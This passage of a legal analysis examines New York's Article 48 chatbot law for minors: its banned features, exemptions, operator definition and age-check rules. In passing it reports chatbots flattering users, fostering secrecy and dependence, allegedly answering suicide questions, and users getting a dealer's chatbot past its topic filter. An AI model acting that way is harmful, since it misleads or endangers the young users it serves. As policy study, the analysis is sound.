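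Sycophancy also includes agreement without praise, such as when a student insists that 7 times 8 is 54 and the chatbot gives in. A good tutor wouldn't do that anyway, so this half of the rule fits education well.

Category (e) covers emotional questions and remarks that go beyond a direct response to the user. Such questions can lead a child to reveal private things she hadn't planned to share, and they turn a request for help into a conversation about her. Brinsa gives a mild borderline example in which a study assistant acknowledges that an assignment is frustrating, although the student never mentioned frustration.

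In a more serious case, a girl might ask for the lowest-calorie soup and add that she hasn't eaten since Tuesday. A caring adult would ask how she was feeling. If a chatbot asked, it might be responding directly to her message, or it might be raising her emotions uninvited, and a cautious operator could decide not to risk it. The chatbot could still tell her that going days without food is dangerous and suggest that she see a doctor, since those remarks concern her body. But testers from Common Sense Media and Stanford had criticized chatbots for missing signs of mental illness, and (e) gives operators a reason to avoid a natural follow-up question.

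### Memory of personal matters

Category (f) removes most of a chatbot's ability to remember the user, which is a large part of what makes a companion feel like a friend. A chatbot may not use personal information that the user gave more than twelve hours ago or in any earlier session, however recent. If a girl mentions her parents' divorce at noon, closes the app and starts a new session at one, the chatbot may not use what she said about the divorce.

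The twelve-hour limit therefore matters only in sessions longer than twelve hours. Brinsa points out that the text doesn't define a session. If reopening Monday's conversation on Tuesday continues the same session, twelve hours becomes the main limit, but if it starts a new one, that limit will almost never apply.

The rule covers the user's health and well-being and "matters personal to the user". That clearly includes a mother's operation but not a spelling preference. A record that a student keeps getting fractions wrong is probably ordinary schoolwork, though some children would consider it private. Dyslexia is a harder case for the operator, because it is arguably health information even if the chatbot uses it only to write shorter paragraphs.

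The text offers a partial way around this because it restricts only information "acquired from the user". On a literal reading, that doesn't cover a peanut allergy that a parent enters in the account settings, or a pupil's dyslexia that a school notes when it sets up a reading program. The chatbot could use the parent's note to warn a child about a candy bar, but it couldn't use what the child herself had told it the day before.

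### Self-harm, secrecy, engagement and sexual content

Hardly anyone defends the behavior in the last four categories, but they also have doubtful edges.

Category (i) covers outputs that endorse, promote or "facilitate" suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or illegal or abusive use of drugs or alcohol. "Facilitate" is the broadest of the three verbs, since a chatbot that neutrally answers a question about a suicide method may well make the act easier without endorsing it. This breadth makes the category easier to apply to a case like that of Amaurie Lacey, whose family alleges that ChatGPT answered questions about suicide.

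Health information can also facilitate harm, depending on who receives it. If a high school wrestler asks how to lose five pounds before Saturday's match, diet tips could be ordinary sports advice, or they could help with disordered eating if he is ill. The text doesn't mention what the operator knew. It also has no exception for advice meant to reduce the risks for teenagers who will drink anyway. A chatbot can tell a 17-year-old not to get into a car with a drunk driver, but advice on pacing his drinks might facilitate unlawful drinking.

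Category (j) protects a child's connections to other people. It forbids encouraging secrecy only when the secrecy is "about interactions with" the chatbot. If a gay teenager asks whether he has to come out to his parents, the chatbot can therefore tell him he may wait until he is ready. If a girl is afraid of a violent father, the safest advice may be to call a hotline and not let him see the conversation. Read literally, the second half of that advice encourages secrecy about the chatbot. The text has no exception for abuse, though a court might well permit the advice, perhaps because the same reply sends her to an appropriate adult.

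Category (k) bans outputs "that optimize user engagement that supersede" the chatbot's safety guardrails. The grammar is tangled, but the likely target is a chatbot that breaks its own safety rules to keep a child talking. The Business Council called the provision vague and circular, and said nobody could tell optimizing engagement from giving a helpful answer. That is less of a problem than it sounds, because a helpful answer violates the provision only if it also overrides a guardrail. It is less clear whether the provision covers a chatbot that is supposed to suggest a break after an hour but offers one more riddle first.

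Item (k) is circular because it refers to the chatbot's own guardrails without listing any that it must have. An operator with strict rules has more to break than a careless one with few rules, so (k), taken alone, gives companies a slight reason to set fewer guardrails.

Category (l) covers written descriptions as well as images, so it includes sexual role-play in text. Its definition of sexually explicit conduct comes from a federal statute, and Congress wrote that definition for pictures, so applying it to words will take some judgment. A health-class explanation of how pregnancy happens describes intercourse, but hardly in the graphic way that the federal definition is meant to cover. It is less clear whether (l) covers a detailed discussion of a sex scene in an assigned novel. Flirting without explicit content falls outside (l), but a chatbot that flirts as a girlfriend would still violate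 (a) and (b).

### An essay, a bad evening and the next day

Most real conversations involve several categories at once. A 15-year-old in Albany asks a general-purpose chatbot for help with an essay on *The Great Gatsby* at seven on Monday evening. Halfway through, she writes that she feels low. On Tuesday afternoon she starts a new session to finish the conclusion. The chatbot could reply in many ways:

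| Moment | Possible reply | Under Article 48 |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, the essay | "Your argument is clear, but the second paragraph needs a quotation" | Allowed |
| Monday, the essay | "This is the best essay anyone has ever written about Gatsby" | Forbidden by (d) |
| Monday, the essay | "I think the ending drags" | Doubtful under (c) |
| Monday, after she says she feels low | "That sounds hard. Has something happened?" | Allowed, as a direct response |
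| Monday, after she says she feels low | "I'm sorry. Is there an adult you could talk to tonight?" | Probably allowed, though "I'm sorry" is a small risk under (a) |
| Monday, after she says she feels low | "I get lonely too, so I know how you feel" | Forbidden by (a), and probably (g) |
| Monday, after she says she feels low | "You can tell me anything, and nobody else needs to know" | Forbidden by (j), and probably (b) |
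| Monday, as she leaves | "Stay a little longer, I worry about you when you go" | Forbidden by (a) and (c) |
| Tuesday, the conclusion | "The conclusion could return to the green light from your first draft" | Allowed, because the draft is not a personal matter |
| Tuesday, the conclusion | "Are you feeling better than yesterday?" | Forbidden by (e) and (f) |
| Tuesday, if she says again that she feels low | "Would it help to talk to someone at school?" | Allowed |
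| Tuesday, if she says again that she feels low | "This is the second day in a row, so it's worth telling someone" | Forbidden by (f) |

A student writing an essay about Gatsby loses little help. The chatbot can criticize her draft, suggest quotations and remember her argument. If she were writing a college application essay about her father's drinking, the chatbot couldn't use Monday's draft on Tuesday unless she pasted it in again, because it contains personal matters.

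The replies forbidden on Monday are also the ones that would turn a homework tool into a confidant, which the Raines allege happened to their son. The rule works less well on Tuesday. A decent teacher would ask "Are you feeling better than yesterday?", but so would a companion app trying to restart an intimate conversation, and the rule doesn't distinguish between them. The final reply in the table is the hardest to object to, since it uses the memory only to send her to someone else.

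### Whether the chatbot may use yesterday's suicidal thoughts

If she had written on Monday that she wanted to die, the memory rule would matter far more. Article 48 would still let the chatbot take her seriously that day, give her the 988 line and suggest that she tell a parent. It couldn't beg her to stay alive for its own sake, as the *Game of Thrones* character did with Sewell Setzer, because (a) and (c) forbid claims of human emotion and emotional appeals of its own. Saying "There are people who would want to know about this" would be much safer legally, and is probably better advice.

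On Tuesday she asks about the conclusion and doesn't mention Monday. A human tutor would watch for further signs, and might check on her or answer an odd question more carefully. But the suicidal thoughts she disclosed on Monday are information about her mental health from a previous session. Category (f) restricts any "use" of that information and has no exception for safety. On its face, it stops the chatbot from using the disclosure to protect her.

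An operator could appeal to section 1804(3), under which Article 48 doesn't "supersede, amend, or repeal" Article 47. That earlier law requires a protocol for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts, so the operator could argue that Article 48 can't forbid a memory that the protocol needs. The argument has some force, but it has two difficulties.

Article 47 doesn't clearly require an operator to remember what a user disclosed. It covers suicidal thoughts that a user expresses, and Davis Polk's *California and New York Launch AI Companion Safety Laws* notes that even what counts as an "expression" of self-harm is ambiguous. An operator that referred the girl to a crisis line on Monday has probably done what Article 47 requires. If it can obey both laws by forgetting the disclosure on Tuesday, a court has little reason to read an exception into Article 48.

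Article 47 may also not apply to the chatbot. Its definition of an AI companion requires both unprompted emotional questions and memory of the user, and Article 48 makes operators withhold the questions and most of the personal memory from minors. An operator could therefore argue that the version it gives to teenagers is not an AI companion under Article 47, so it has no duty to refer them to a crisis service. The state could reply that the product as a whole still qualifies because adults can use the full version. A court would probably try to avoid the perverse result of a child-safety law weakening the crisis duty for children, but nothing in Article 48 addresses the point.

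The strict reading still leaves some protection. If the girl writes anything worrying on Tuesday, the chatbot can respond fully to that message. An operator could show crisis numbers to every teenager in every session, because doing so doesn't use anything a teenager has disclosed. The operator could perhaps also alert a parent on Tuesday about what she wrote on Monday, because the opening words of section 1800(8) concern what a design feature does "during" an interaction, and an email to a parent is sent outside one.

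The attorney general is unlikely to sue a company for remembering that a child was suicidal and trying to help her. But company lawyers don't usually advise clients to break a law on the assumption that nobody will enforce it, so many operators may switch the memory off. A one-sentence exception for protecting the user from serious harm would solve the problem and would also cover the peanut allergy.

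### Objections to the wording

Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told LaCasse that New York's categories are "broadly worded and somewhat undefined". She said it was "unclear where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". The text largely supports her criticism. It defines "person" and "minor", but not "flattery", "personal opinions", "emotional appeals" or "session".

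The best defense of the imprecise wording is that precise definitions are easier to evade. An operator could evade Article 47's, for example, by dropping a single feature. Section 1803 also lets the attorney general write regulations to carry out Article 48, which could include examples of lawful praise or a definition of a session. Until she does, operators will have to guess what the law allows, and they will probably guess cautiously. Whether the wording is too vague to be constitutional is a question for the courts.

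The Business Council's objections are more specific, so the enacted text answers some of them. The AI tutor the council worried about may have to drop "I think" from its praise, but it can still tell a student that her answer is right and explain what is good about it. The council was wrong that "How can I help you today?" is an emotion-based question. It had a better point about mental health tools that open with "How are you feeling?", because (e) appears to forbid that question unless the user has just asked for a check-in.

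The council also objected that the bill had no exemption for education, and argued that poorer students, who use AI in place of private tutors, would lose most. *AI Companions Risk Over-Regulation with State Legislation* (2025), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, had argued that companion tutors could help students without judging them and adapt to their learning style and pace.

Bores answered business opponents by saying that lawmakers could no longer tell New York parents "we are not taking the safety of their children seriously", Bloomberg Government reports. His answer doesn't address tutoring, but Common Sense Media does in its fact sheet, arguing that children who start with schoolwork and move on to personal subjects are more likely to treat the replies as advice from a trusted friend. That is a good reason not to exempt homework tools, and it matches the Raines' account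 of how Adam came to rely on ChatGPT.

A tutoring chatbot can still explain, correct, set quizzes and adjust to a student's mistakes within a session, but it loses some warmth and its memory of what the student has disclosed about any learning difficulties. The children in Kim's study found a plain chatbot about as helpful as a warm one, which suggests that the loss of warmth may be tolerable. However, they were reading about an everyday social problem, not struggling with algebra for a term.

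The trade group CCIA took up the same theme when it asked Hochul for a veto. Its July 1 letter, *S 9051/A 10379* (2026), partly objects to language that was no longer in the bill. It quotes the old rule against putting flattery "over the user's safety", which the sponsors had replaced in May. The enacted rule is broader, so CCIA could have made a stronger argument by quoting it. The letter also treats simulated companionship as banned by the bill itself, but under (h) the ban requires a regulation first.

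The law allows a chatbot to write a story full of grief, love and bad advice, because the characters' feelings are not the chatbot's own and a story can depict self-harm without promoting it. CCIA therefore exaggerated when it predicted that the bill would "effectively eliminate" AI creative writing. The law does threaten interactive fiction, in which the chatbot speaks as a living character and the teenager answers. Interactive fiction includes harmless fantasy adventures as well as the kind of role-play Sewell Setzer did on Character.AI.

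CCIA makes a stronger point about special education. Some tools use emotional engagement to motivate children, such as an animated character that expresses delight when an autistic boy starts a conversation. Category (a) forbids this display of emotion, even with consent from his parents or teacher. Supporters could reply that such a child may be especially likely to become attached, but that risk would justify supervision as much as a ban.

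CCIA objects that the ban on encouraging a child "to self-isolate" could stop chatbots from giving public health warnings. Health agencies did use that phrase for staying home with Covid-19, so the objection holds if the phrase is read literally. But courts usually interpret an ambiguous phrase by the words around it, and this one appears between keeping the chatbot secret and refusing help from adults, so it most naturally means cutting oneself off from other people. A chatbot can still tell a boy with the flu to stay home until his fever is gone, and suggesting that he call a friend would remove most of the remaining doubt.

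## The text passed in June 2026: which chatbots and companies are covered

The definitions in the enacted text of Article 48 cover much more than companion chatbots, although news reports mostly present the article as a law on companion chatbots. The Associated Press describes features that operators may not offer when "a companion chatbot" interacts with a child, and LaCasse and MultiState use the same term.

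### The definition of a covered AI companion

Section 1800(5) of the New York State Senate's text defines a covered AI companion as a generative AI system with a natural-language interface that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs". A product must meet every part of that definition to be covered.

Generative AI means models that produce new text, images, audio or other content by imitating patterns in existing data. This definition excludes older chatbots that choose from prewritten replies, such as a character scripted to answer "I love you too" whenever a child types "goodnight".

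A natural-language interface lets people use ordinary sentences instead of menus or code. The text covers both writing and sound, so both chat windows and voice assistants meet this requirement.

The text doesn't define "ongoing, adaptive responses". The phrase most naturally means that the system keeps replying and that its replies depend on what the user has written. If a student asks ChatGPT to explain photosynthesis and then types "simpler", she gets a simpler explanation. Claude and Gemini do the same. An operator could argue that "ongoing" requires a connection lasting weeks, but Article 47 uses "sustained" for that, and Article 48's sponsors didn't repeat that word here.

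Some products are harder to classify. An image generator that makes one picture per request may not be "ongoing". An AI summary above search results answers once, but if people can ask it follow-up questions, it is hard to distinguish from a chatbot.

The definition does not mention friendship, emotion or marketing. OpenAI's best argument against coverage would probably be the label "companion", since few people would call ChatGPT one. Courts sometimes give weight to the ordinary meaning of a defined term. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the US Supreme Court considered the ordinary meaning of "chemical weapon" when it interpreted a very broad definition of that phrase.

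The argument is weak here because section 1800(5) adds that the term "includes but is not limited to an AI companion". Those words would make no sense if the law covered only companions. The legislature would also have had little reason to exempt customer-service and research tools from such a law.

### The paragraph that Article 48 leaves out

Article 48 defines "AI companion" by reference to paragraphs (a) and (b) of the definition in Article 47. In the New York State Senate's text, paragraph (a) contains the three-part test of memory, unprompted emotional questions and personal dialogue. Paragraph (b) adds that a human relationship can be intimate, romantic or platonic.

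Article 47's exclusions are all in paragraph (c), which Article 48 doesn't incorporate. They cover customer-service systems, internal business tools, and systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical help. Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws “RAISE” the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*, a law firm's guide, describes the last exclusion as covering systems "used primarily" for such work, but under the text it depends on how a system is designed and marketed. A company could therefore claim the exclusion for a chatbot designed and marketed as an office tool, even if most of its teenage users talked to it about dating.

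ChatGPT meets the broader definition whether or not it is also an AI companion, so the omission of paragraph (c) is less important for it. The reference to Article 47 probably adds only a few unusual products. Article 47's test applies to any kind of AI, so Article 48 also covers a companion that uses machine learning to choose among prewritten messages, if it passes the three-part test.

The legislature could have copied the exclusions, as it did in another New York law, Article 45-B. That law also takes effect on January 1, 2027, and covers online platforms where children can message other users and either post media or play games. New York State Senate's *Section 1539 Definitions* (2026) adopts Article 47's whole definition, including paragraph (c), and adds an exclusion for game characters that stay within the fiction and don't discuss the user's real life. Article 45-B may have come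 from Hochul's January proposal on platforms' chatbot features, since it has a separate term for an AI companion built into a platform.

### The three exemptions

Article 48 has exemptions of its own, in section 1801(2). They apply when an operator makes a chatbot available "solely" for one of these purposes:

- customer service, or information about a business's products, services and accounts;
- efficiency improvements, or research or technical assistance;
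- a business's internal purposes or employee productivity.

The exemptions depend on how an operator offers the chatbot, so the same language model can be exempt inside a bank's app but not inside ChatGPT. The first two exemptions also require the chatbot to be "unable to respond on topics outside of the specified purpose". Fox Rothschild's summary of the bill lists the exemptions without this condition, so a company relying on the summary could wrongly conclude that any research assistant is exempt.

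"Unable" is a hard standard for a product built on a language model to meet. The model can discuss almost anything, so the operator has to restrict it with instructions and filters, which users enjoy getting around. In December 2023, people persuaded a California Chevrolet dealer's chatbot to write computer code. On a strict reading, one such success would show that the chatbot was able to respond on other topics. A court might treat a chatbot that reliably refuses as "unable", but the text contains no phrase such as "reasonable efforts" to support that reading.

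A company that loses the exemption doesn't automatically break the law, though. If a bank's chatbot can be talked into discussing Napoleon, the bank has to follow the same rules as OpenAI, but it violates them only if the chatbot also flatters the customer, claims to have feelings or does something else on the list. Few banks need their chatbots to do any of that, so the easiest course for most is to remove those features and not rely on the exemption.

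That would also avoid a problem when a customer asking a bank's chatbot about an overdraft types that he wants to die. Giving him the number for the 988 crisis line has nothing to do with his overdraft, so the reply, read literally, might fall outside the chatbot's specified purpose. No sensible court would punish the bank for it, but the question doesn't arise if the chatbot has none of the restricted features.

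The exemption for research raises the opposite problem, because research is an activity that can be about anything. The maker of a general research tool could argue that no topic is outside its purpose. If courts accepted that argument, ChatGPT could nearly qualify by calling itself a research assistant, and the exemption would leave little of the law in effect. A court would more likely ask whether the tool also responds to a user who says she is lonely and wants to chat.

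The exemption for internal business use applies whether or not the chatbot can discuss other topics. A 17-year-old with a summer job at a supermarket can therefore use the staff chatbot with every feature switched on, even if it will also discuss her breakup. The exemption's wording is garbled, but this seems to be the intention.

### Eight products

The table applies the definition and the exemptions to products that a teenager in New York might use.

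| Product | Does it meet the definition? | Is it exempt? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | No, because it responds on any subject |
| A Character.AI persona | Yes | No, because entertainment is not a listed purpose |
| A bank's service bot | Yes, if a language model writes its replies | Yes, if it can't discuss anything except the bank's services |
| A school tutoring bot | Yes | Probably not, because teaching is not a listed purpose |
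| A coding assistant | Yes | Only if it can't respond on subjects other than its technical work |
| A talking toy | Yes, if a language model writes its replies, but not if it plays recordings | No |
| A game character | Yes, if a language model writes its lines, but not if a human scripted them | No |
| A model run at home | Yes, once it has a chat interface | No, but there may be no operator |

Many coding assistants are general-purpose models attached to a code editor. If one will write a student a poem or give her advice about her boyfriend, the "technical assistance" exemption doesn't apply to it.

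The maker of a tutoring bot that teaches only algebra could make a better case for an exemption. It might call the lessons technical assistance, or argue that the bot helps students work efficiently. Both arguments are strained, and the sponsors declined to add an exemption for education when the Business Council asked for one.

Whether Article 48 covers a toy depends on technology that a child can't see. The law covers a plush bear whose language model composes the sentence "I love you," but not an identical bear that plays a recording of it. The distinction makes some sense, since only the bear with the language model can keep the conversation going. MultiState also reported in June that New York had adopted a five-year moratorium on children's toys that use AI, so that a task force can study how they affect development. A moratorium would be a much bigger obstacle for toy makers than Article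 48.

The law lacks an exemption like the one in Article 45-B, which game studios might reasonably have expected. As a result, if an AI-generated blacksmith in a fantasy game improvises the line "My father built this forge," he is suggesting that he is a human character, which category (a) forbids for any player who hasn't passed an age check. The same line is allowed in a script written by a human. The deaths behind the law are unlikely to have raised concerns about such characters, and the difference between the two laws may be an oversight. But courts often treat such differences as deliberate, particularly when a legislature passed the laws within weeks of each other.

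### Who counts as the operator

An operator is any person or business that "provides a covered AI companion to a user". The definition sets no minimum size or revenue, and "person" includes individuals as well as companies. OpenAI is an operator when someone uses ChatGPT, and so is a student who builds a small chatbot and puts it online for strangers to use.

The definition also lists any "member, affiliate, subsidiary or beneficial owner" of a business. A beneficial owner is someone who owns a stake in a company, even if it is registered in someone else's name. The wording is ambiguous about who has to provide the chatbot. If it is enough for the business to provide it, anyone with a few shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, is an operator of Gemini. If the owner has to provide it personally, the extra words add almost nothing, because the definition already covers anyone who provides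 a chatbot.

A court would probably choose a reading between those and include parent companies or owners that take part in offering the product. Article 48 lets a court hold affiliates jointly liable if they arranged their corporate structure to avoid liability. That provision would have little use if every affiliate were already an operator.

Many chatbots involve two companies. For example, a tutoring business may pay OpenAI for access to a model and offer it to students under its own name and in its own chat window. The tutoring business is the operator because it provides the chatbot to the student. Brinsa warns brands in this position not to assume that only their vendor is responsible for compliance.

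OpenAI probably isn't an operator in that arrangement, because it supplies a model to a business rather than a companion to a user. The definition of an operator in the January print would probably have covered it as an indirect provider, but the sponsors dropped that wording. The enacted definition also omits "operates for", which Article 47 uses alongside "provides".

The narrower definition puts the duty on the company that may be least able to carry it out. The tutoring business can switch off memory and tell the model not to claim to have feelings, but it can't retrain the model to be less sycophantic. Only OpenAI can do that properly, and it has no duty under Article 48 toward the tutoring company's students. The tutoring company can choose a different supplier. A small company asking on its own would have very little influence, but enough such customers might persuade developers to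 offer a less flattering model.

Users write many of the characters on Character.AI. A 15-year-old who creates a vampire character for other people to talk to has arguably provided them with a companion, but Character.AI is much more naturally considered the operator because it runs the system and gives them access to it.

A model run at home may have no operator other than the person using it. Some developers publish models that anyone can download, and a boy who installs one on his own computer is providing it to himself. The law excludes people acting as operators from its definition of users, so nobody owes him a duty. The developer published only a file, which needs other software before it can hold a conversation. If the boy runs the model in a company's ready-made chat app, that company has a weaker claim than the developer to be outside the law. If his father sets it up for him, the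 father is literally an operator, though the attorney general seems very unlikely to sue him.

It is unclear whether a public school district is an operator. The definition of a person lists corporations and "any other form of business enterprise", which suggests it means private bodies, but New York law classes school districts as municipal corporations. Either way, the company that provides a chatbot to the district's pupils would have to comply. Article 48 covers use at school and work as well as personal use, unless an exemption applies, whereas Article 47 protects only people using a companion "for personal use".

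The enacted text also defines a "responsible party", meaning an operator or any individual who controls an operator's compliance, but never uses the term again. The January version used it to identify whom injured users could sue. The May print removed the provision for private lawsuits but kept the definition. Executives could still be sued by the attorney general, who can sue "any person" who commits an unlawful practice.

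### Users must be physically in New York

Article 48 applies to conduct that takes place at least partly in New York, and section 1805 treats conduct as wholly outside the state if the user is physically outside it. The company's location and the user's home address don't matter, so a teenager from Ohio is protected while visiting Manhattan. A teenager from Buffalo loses that protection during a day trip to Toronto, and one who travels from Jersey City to Manhattan mid-conversation gains it on entering New York.

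Companies usually estimate a user's location from the device's internet address. The estimate can be wrong near a state border, and a virtual private network (VPN) can make a phone in Brooklyn appear to be in Chicago. Under the law, a user is a "covered minor" only if the operator has actual knowledge that the user is a minor, but there is no similar requirement about location. An operator that relies on a reasonable but wrong estimate has no express defense. It can avoid the problem by applying New York's rules everywhere, but that would also change its product for people in states that don't require it.

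Foreign operators have the same duties toward users in New York. CCIA warned legislators in June that the bill could push minors toward foreign companions or gray-market services. The difficulty with these services is mainly enforcement, not the law's wording, as with most internet laws, but a teenager who wants a chatbot girlfriend can easily find one elsewhere if Character.AI won't provide one.

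### The dispute over how many products the law covers

In its May memo, the Business Council said the definition covered "every generative AI tool with a text or voice interface". It listed homework tools, reading and accessibility apps, office software, coding assistants, shopping assistants and university research tools, and argued that none posed the dangers of companion chatbots.

The council is close to right about the definition, but it is wrong to say that none of the products poses those dangers, because the Raines say their son first came to ChatGPT for homework help. The council also weakens its case by preferring the definition of a chatbot in another New York bill, S7263, which covers systems that "simulate human-like conversation" to provide information and services. ChatGPT would meet that definition too.

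CCIA (2026) made a similar complaint when it asked for a veto in July, citing AI tutors, language apps and research tools. It used the definition's old name, but the objection still applies. CCIA also warned, less fairly, that the bill could cover customer service chatbots, without mentioning that the bill exempts them if they stick to the subject.

Supporters reply that the danger comes from how a chatbot behaves, not how a company sells it. *Advanced AI Chatbots*, Common Sense Media's fact sheet for legislators, argues that more young people use general-purpose chatbots than companions, and that general-purpose chatbots "can produce the same types of harm".

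This answer is convincing for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Any companion company could have avoided a law limited to products sold as companions by changing its advertising. Supporters can also point out that a broad definition would require few changes to a tool with none of the restricted features, such as a reading app that highlights difficult words.

The answer is weaker for narrow tools that need some of those features to work. A wellness app that helps a runner recover from a knee injury has to use what the runner reported last week, which category (f) forbids. Ordering lunch from a chatbot that plays a waiter is a good way to practice Spanish, but the waiter is a human character, so category (a) applies. A greeting such as "¿Cómo estás?" may also count as an unprompted question about the student's emotions.

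Legislators could have exempted teaching and health chatbots too, on the same condition that they stay on their subject. A chatbot that can discuss only Spanish lessons is a poor substitute for a friend. The attorney general can write regulations to carry out the law, but she probably could not use them to add an exemption that the legislature left out.

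## The text passed in June 2026: how operators must check age

Section 1801(1) of Article 48 makes the restricted features depend both on what the operator knows about a user's age and on whether the user has passed an approved check. The two conditions combine as follows:

| User | Does the operator know the user is a minor? | Has the user passed an approved check? | May the operator provide the features? |
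|---|---|---|---|
| A 15-year-old who gave her real birth date | Yes | No | No |
| A 45-year-old who passed a face scan | No | Yes | Yes |
| A 45-year-old who has never taken a check | No | No | No |
| A 15-year-old who has never taken a check | No | No | No |
| A 17-year-old who passed a check as an adult | No | Yes | Apparently yes |
| The same 17-year-old after the operator learns her age | Yes | Yes | No |
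| A 22-year-old who failed a face scan by mistake | No | No | Not until he passes another check or wins an appeal |

### What "actual knowledge" does

An operator can avoid the duties toward minors in California's SB 243 by never learning a user's age. Article 48 also uses the phrase "actual knowledge", but an operator that never asks still violates the requirement to check age with an approved method.

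The bill's actual-knowledge standard and its requirement to check everyone's age cover different situations, although the Business Council argued in its May memo that they contradict each other. The check is for users whose ages the operator doesn't know, and the knowledge standard applies when the operator later learns that a user who passed a check is a minor.

Section 1804 refers to determining a user's "minor or adult status", which is a fact about the user rather than the operator's records. An operator could still argue that, because a "covered minor" is someone it knows to be a minor, it only has to determine what it knows, which it can do by searching its own records. But that reading would make the approved methods pointless.

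If an approved check classifies a 17-year-old as an adult, the operator appears to be protected from liability, because it used a permitted method and has no knowledge that she is a minor. Without this protection, an operator would be liable for every mistake made by a method the state allows.

The protection may not last long with a chatbot, because people tell chatbots about themselves. If she types "I'm a junior and my mom took my phone", it is unclear whether the company now knows her age or its software has only processed the sentence. Kelley Drye's *AGs Fight to Keep Kids Safe* (2025), a law firm's account of the attorney general's proposed rules for Article 45, lists a minor's own declaration as a source of actual knowledge if the operator can reasonably associate it with a user. "I'm 14", typed into a logged-in account, looks much like such a declaration, but it could also be a line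 from a story or a parent quoting a child.

Shared devices are another problem. If a father passes the check and his daughter then uses his tablet, the operator has determined his age but not hers. Read strictly, the law forbids the features for her even though the operator does not know she is using the tablet. An operator would probably argue that it had checked the account holder and taken reasonable steps against misuse.

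### The attorney general's rules

Article 48 uses the age-checking methods approved under Article 45, the social media law. The attorney general had not finished the Article 45 rules when the chatbot bill passed in June. Her office released the final version on July 28, 2026, and it takes effect on January 25, 2027, according to Inside Privacy's *New York Publishes Final SAFE for Kids Act Rules*, a post on a law firm's blog. Biometric Update's *New York puts accuracy minimums for age assurance into effect* mistakenly attributes the rules to the legislature.

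The rules apply to platforms on which people spend at least 20% of their time on personalized feeds. They also matter for chatbots without feeds, because Article 48 adopts the rules' permitted methods of checking age.

ZwillGen's *New York’s Final Rules for Kids Set a New Benchmark* (2026), another law firm's summary, describes three kinds of permitted methods. Age verification confirms a birth date from an identity document or official record. Age estimation uses a physical or behavioral characteristic, for example from a selfie or voice recording. Age inference uses other verified information, such as the history of an email address or existing activity on the platform.

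An operator can choose among them, but each method has to meet limits on how many minors it wrongly classifies as adults. Biometric Update gives the limits by age:

| Age of the minor | Largest share a method may pass as adults |
|---|---|
| 0–7 | 0.1% |
| 8–13 | 1% |
| 14–15 | 2% |
| 16 | 8% |
| 17 | 15% |

These are legal limits, not measurements of how well any product works. They are looser for ages closer to 18 because a 17-year-old looks and behaves much like an 18-year-old, and because mistaking a 17-year-old for an adult presumably does less harm than mistaking a seven-year-old for one.

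A method must also detect at least 98% of attempts to get around it, such as holding an adult's photograph up to the camera. An accredited outside body must test and certify every method each year, and the operator must keep the results for at least ten years.

The percentages exclude inconclusive results, which could matter a lot. According to Winecoff (2026), in *As Age Assurance Moves Into Practice, What Can Policymakers Learn*, an operator may presume a user is an adult if every method it offers is inconclusive and it has no other actual knowledge that the user is a minor. A 16-year-old with a bad camera and a new email address might therefore be treated as an adult without counting as an error. But certification also measures how often a method is inconclusive, so testers should at least notice one that rarely gives an answer.

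It is also unclear whether that presumption applies to Article 48, which requires an operator to "determine" that the user isn't a minor. An operator could reasonably argue that it followed the Article 45 rules in full. The attorney general could answer that the law adopts the methods permitted under Article 45, and that giving up after several failed attempts isn't one of them.

The rules don't limit the share of adults a method may wrongly block. Testers must measure that share, and adults can appeal, but Winecoff argues that without a limit, operators have a reason to choose methods that block too many adults. A social media company loses advertising revenue when it blocks adults, which gives it some reason to avoid doing so. A chatbot company has a similar reason if adults are willing to pay for the restricted features, but little reason otherwise.

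### The fallback for January

Article 48 takes effect 24 days before the Article 45 rules do. Section 1804 sets a temporary standard for the gap, requiring chatbot operators to use a "reasonable age assurance method" from January 1 through at least January 24.

*NetChoice sues to block New York's social media feed rules* (2026), a local news report from November 28, describes a technology trade group's request that a federal judge block the Article 45 rules on feeds and overnight alerts. If the judge stopped all the rules from taking effect, chatbot operators would remain under section 1804 for longer. A narrower order that protected only the group's members from enforcement over their feeds might leave the age-check rules in effect for chatbots.

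Section 1804 is also ambiguous. The fallback applies "to the extent" that rules under Article 48 "or" rules under Article 45 are not in effect. If the attorney general writes no rules under Article 48, an operator could claim that the easier fallback applies indefinitely. The better reading is that the fallback fills only the gap left by the missing rules, so once the Article 45 rules are in force, they govern the choice of method.

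In the New York State Senate's text, the temporary standard has several parts:

- The method must reasonably guard against circumvention and minimize how much of the collected information the operator keeps.
- The operator can accept a user's own statement of age only if the user says he is a minor.
- The operator must offer more than one method.
- At least one method must either work without government identification or let the user stay anonymous to the operator.

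The one-sided rule on self-declaration makes sense because children have a reason to lie about their age and adults have little. It also lets adults avoid flattery and simulated friendship by saying they are minors. Under this rule, ticking a box that reads "I am 18 or older" does not establish that a user is an adult.

An operator could satisfy the last requirement with two document checks. If an outside company inspects a passport and tells the operator only that the user is an adult, the user remains anonymous to the operator. The Article 45 rules prevent operators from relying on document checks alone by requiring at least one method that needs no government ID, and they require the same for appeals.

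The temporary standard is stricter in another respect. Section 1804 always requires a choice of methods, while Winecoff notes that the Article 45 rules generally don't. An operator that offers only a face scan would fail the temporary standard on January 24 but might comply with the Article 45 rules the next day, if the scan was certified.

The text doesn't specify whether users whose age an operator checked in early January with a reasonable but uncertified method must take a new check on January 25. Section 1801(1) refers to methods that "are permissible", which could mean permissible at the time of the check or when the operator provides the feature. An operator can avoid the question by using a certified method from the start.

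### How the checks work

In a document check, the user photographs a driver's license or passport. Software reads the birth date and looks for signs of forgery. It usually also compares the document's photo with a new selfie, so that a minor can't use an older sibling's license. This is the most precise method because it uses an exact date, but it fails for adults who have no suitable document or won't send one to a chatbot company.

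Facial age estimation can work without identifying anyone. Developers train a program on many faces of known age, and it learns which patterns go with which ages. Given a new selfie, it returns an estimated age, such as 23.4. Many systems also prompt users to turn their head or blink, to check that the camera is pointing at a living person.

The estimate is approximate. When NIST, the US standards agency, tested six programs in 2024, the most accurate was off by an average of about three years on a set of visa photographs. These programs can easily tell a nine-year-old from a 40-year-old, but not a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old. To keep most 17-year-olds out, an operator has to set the pass mark well above 18, perhaps at 22 or 25. Many 19- and 20-year-olds will then fail and need another way to prove their age.

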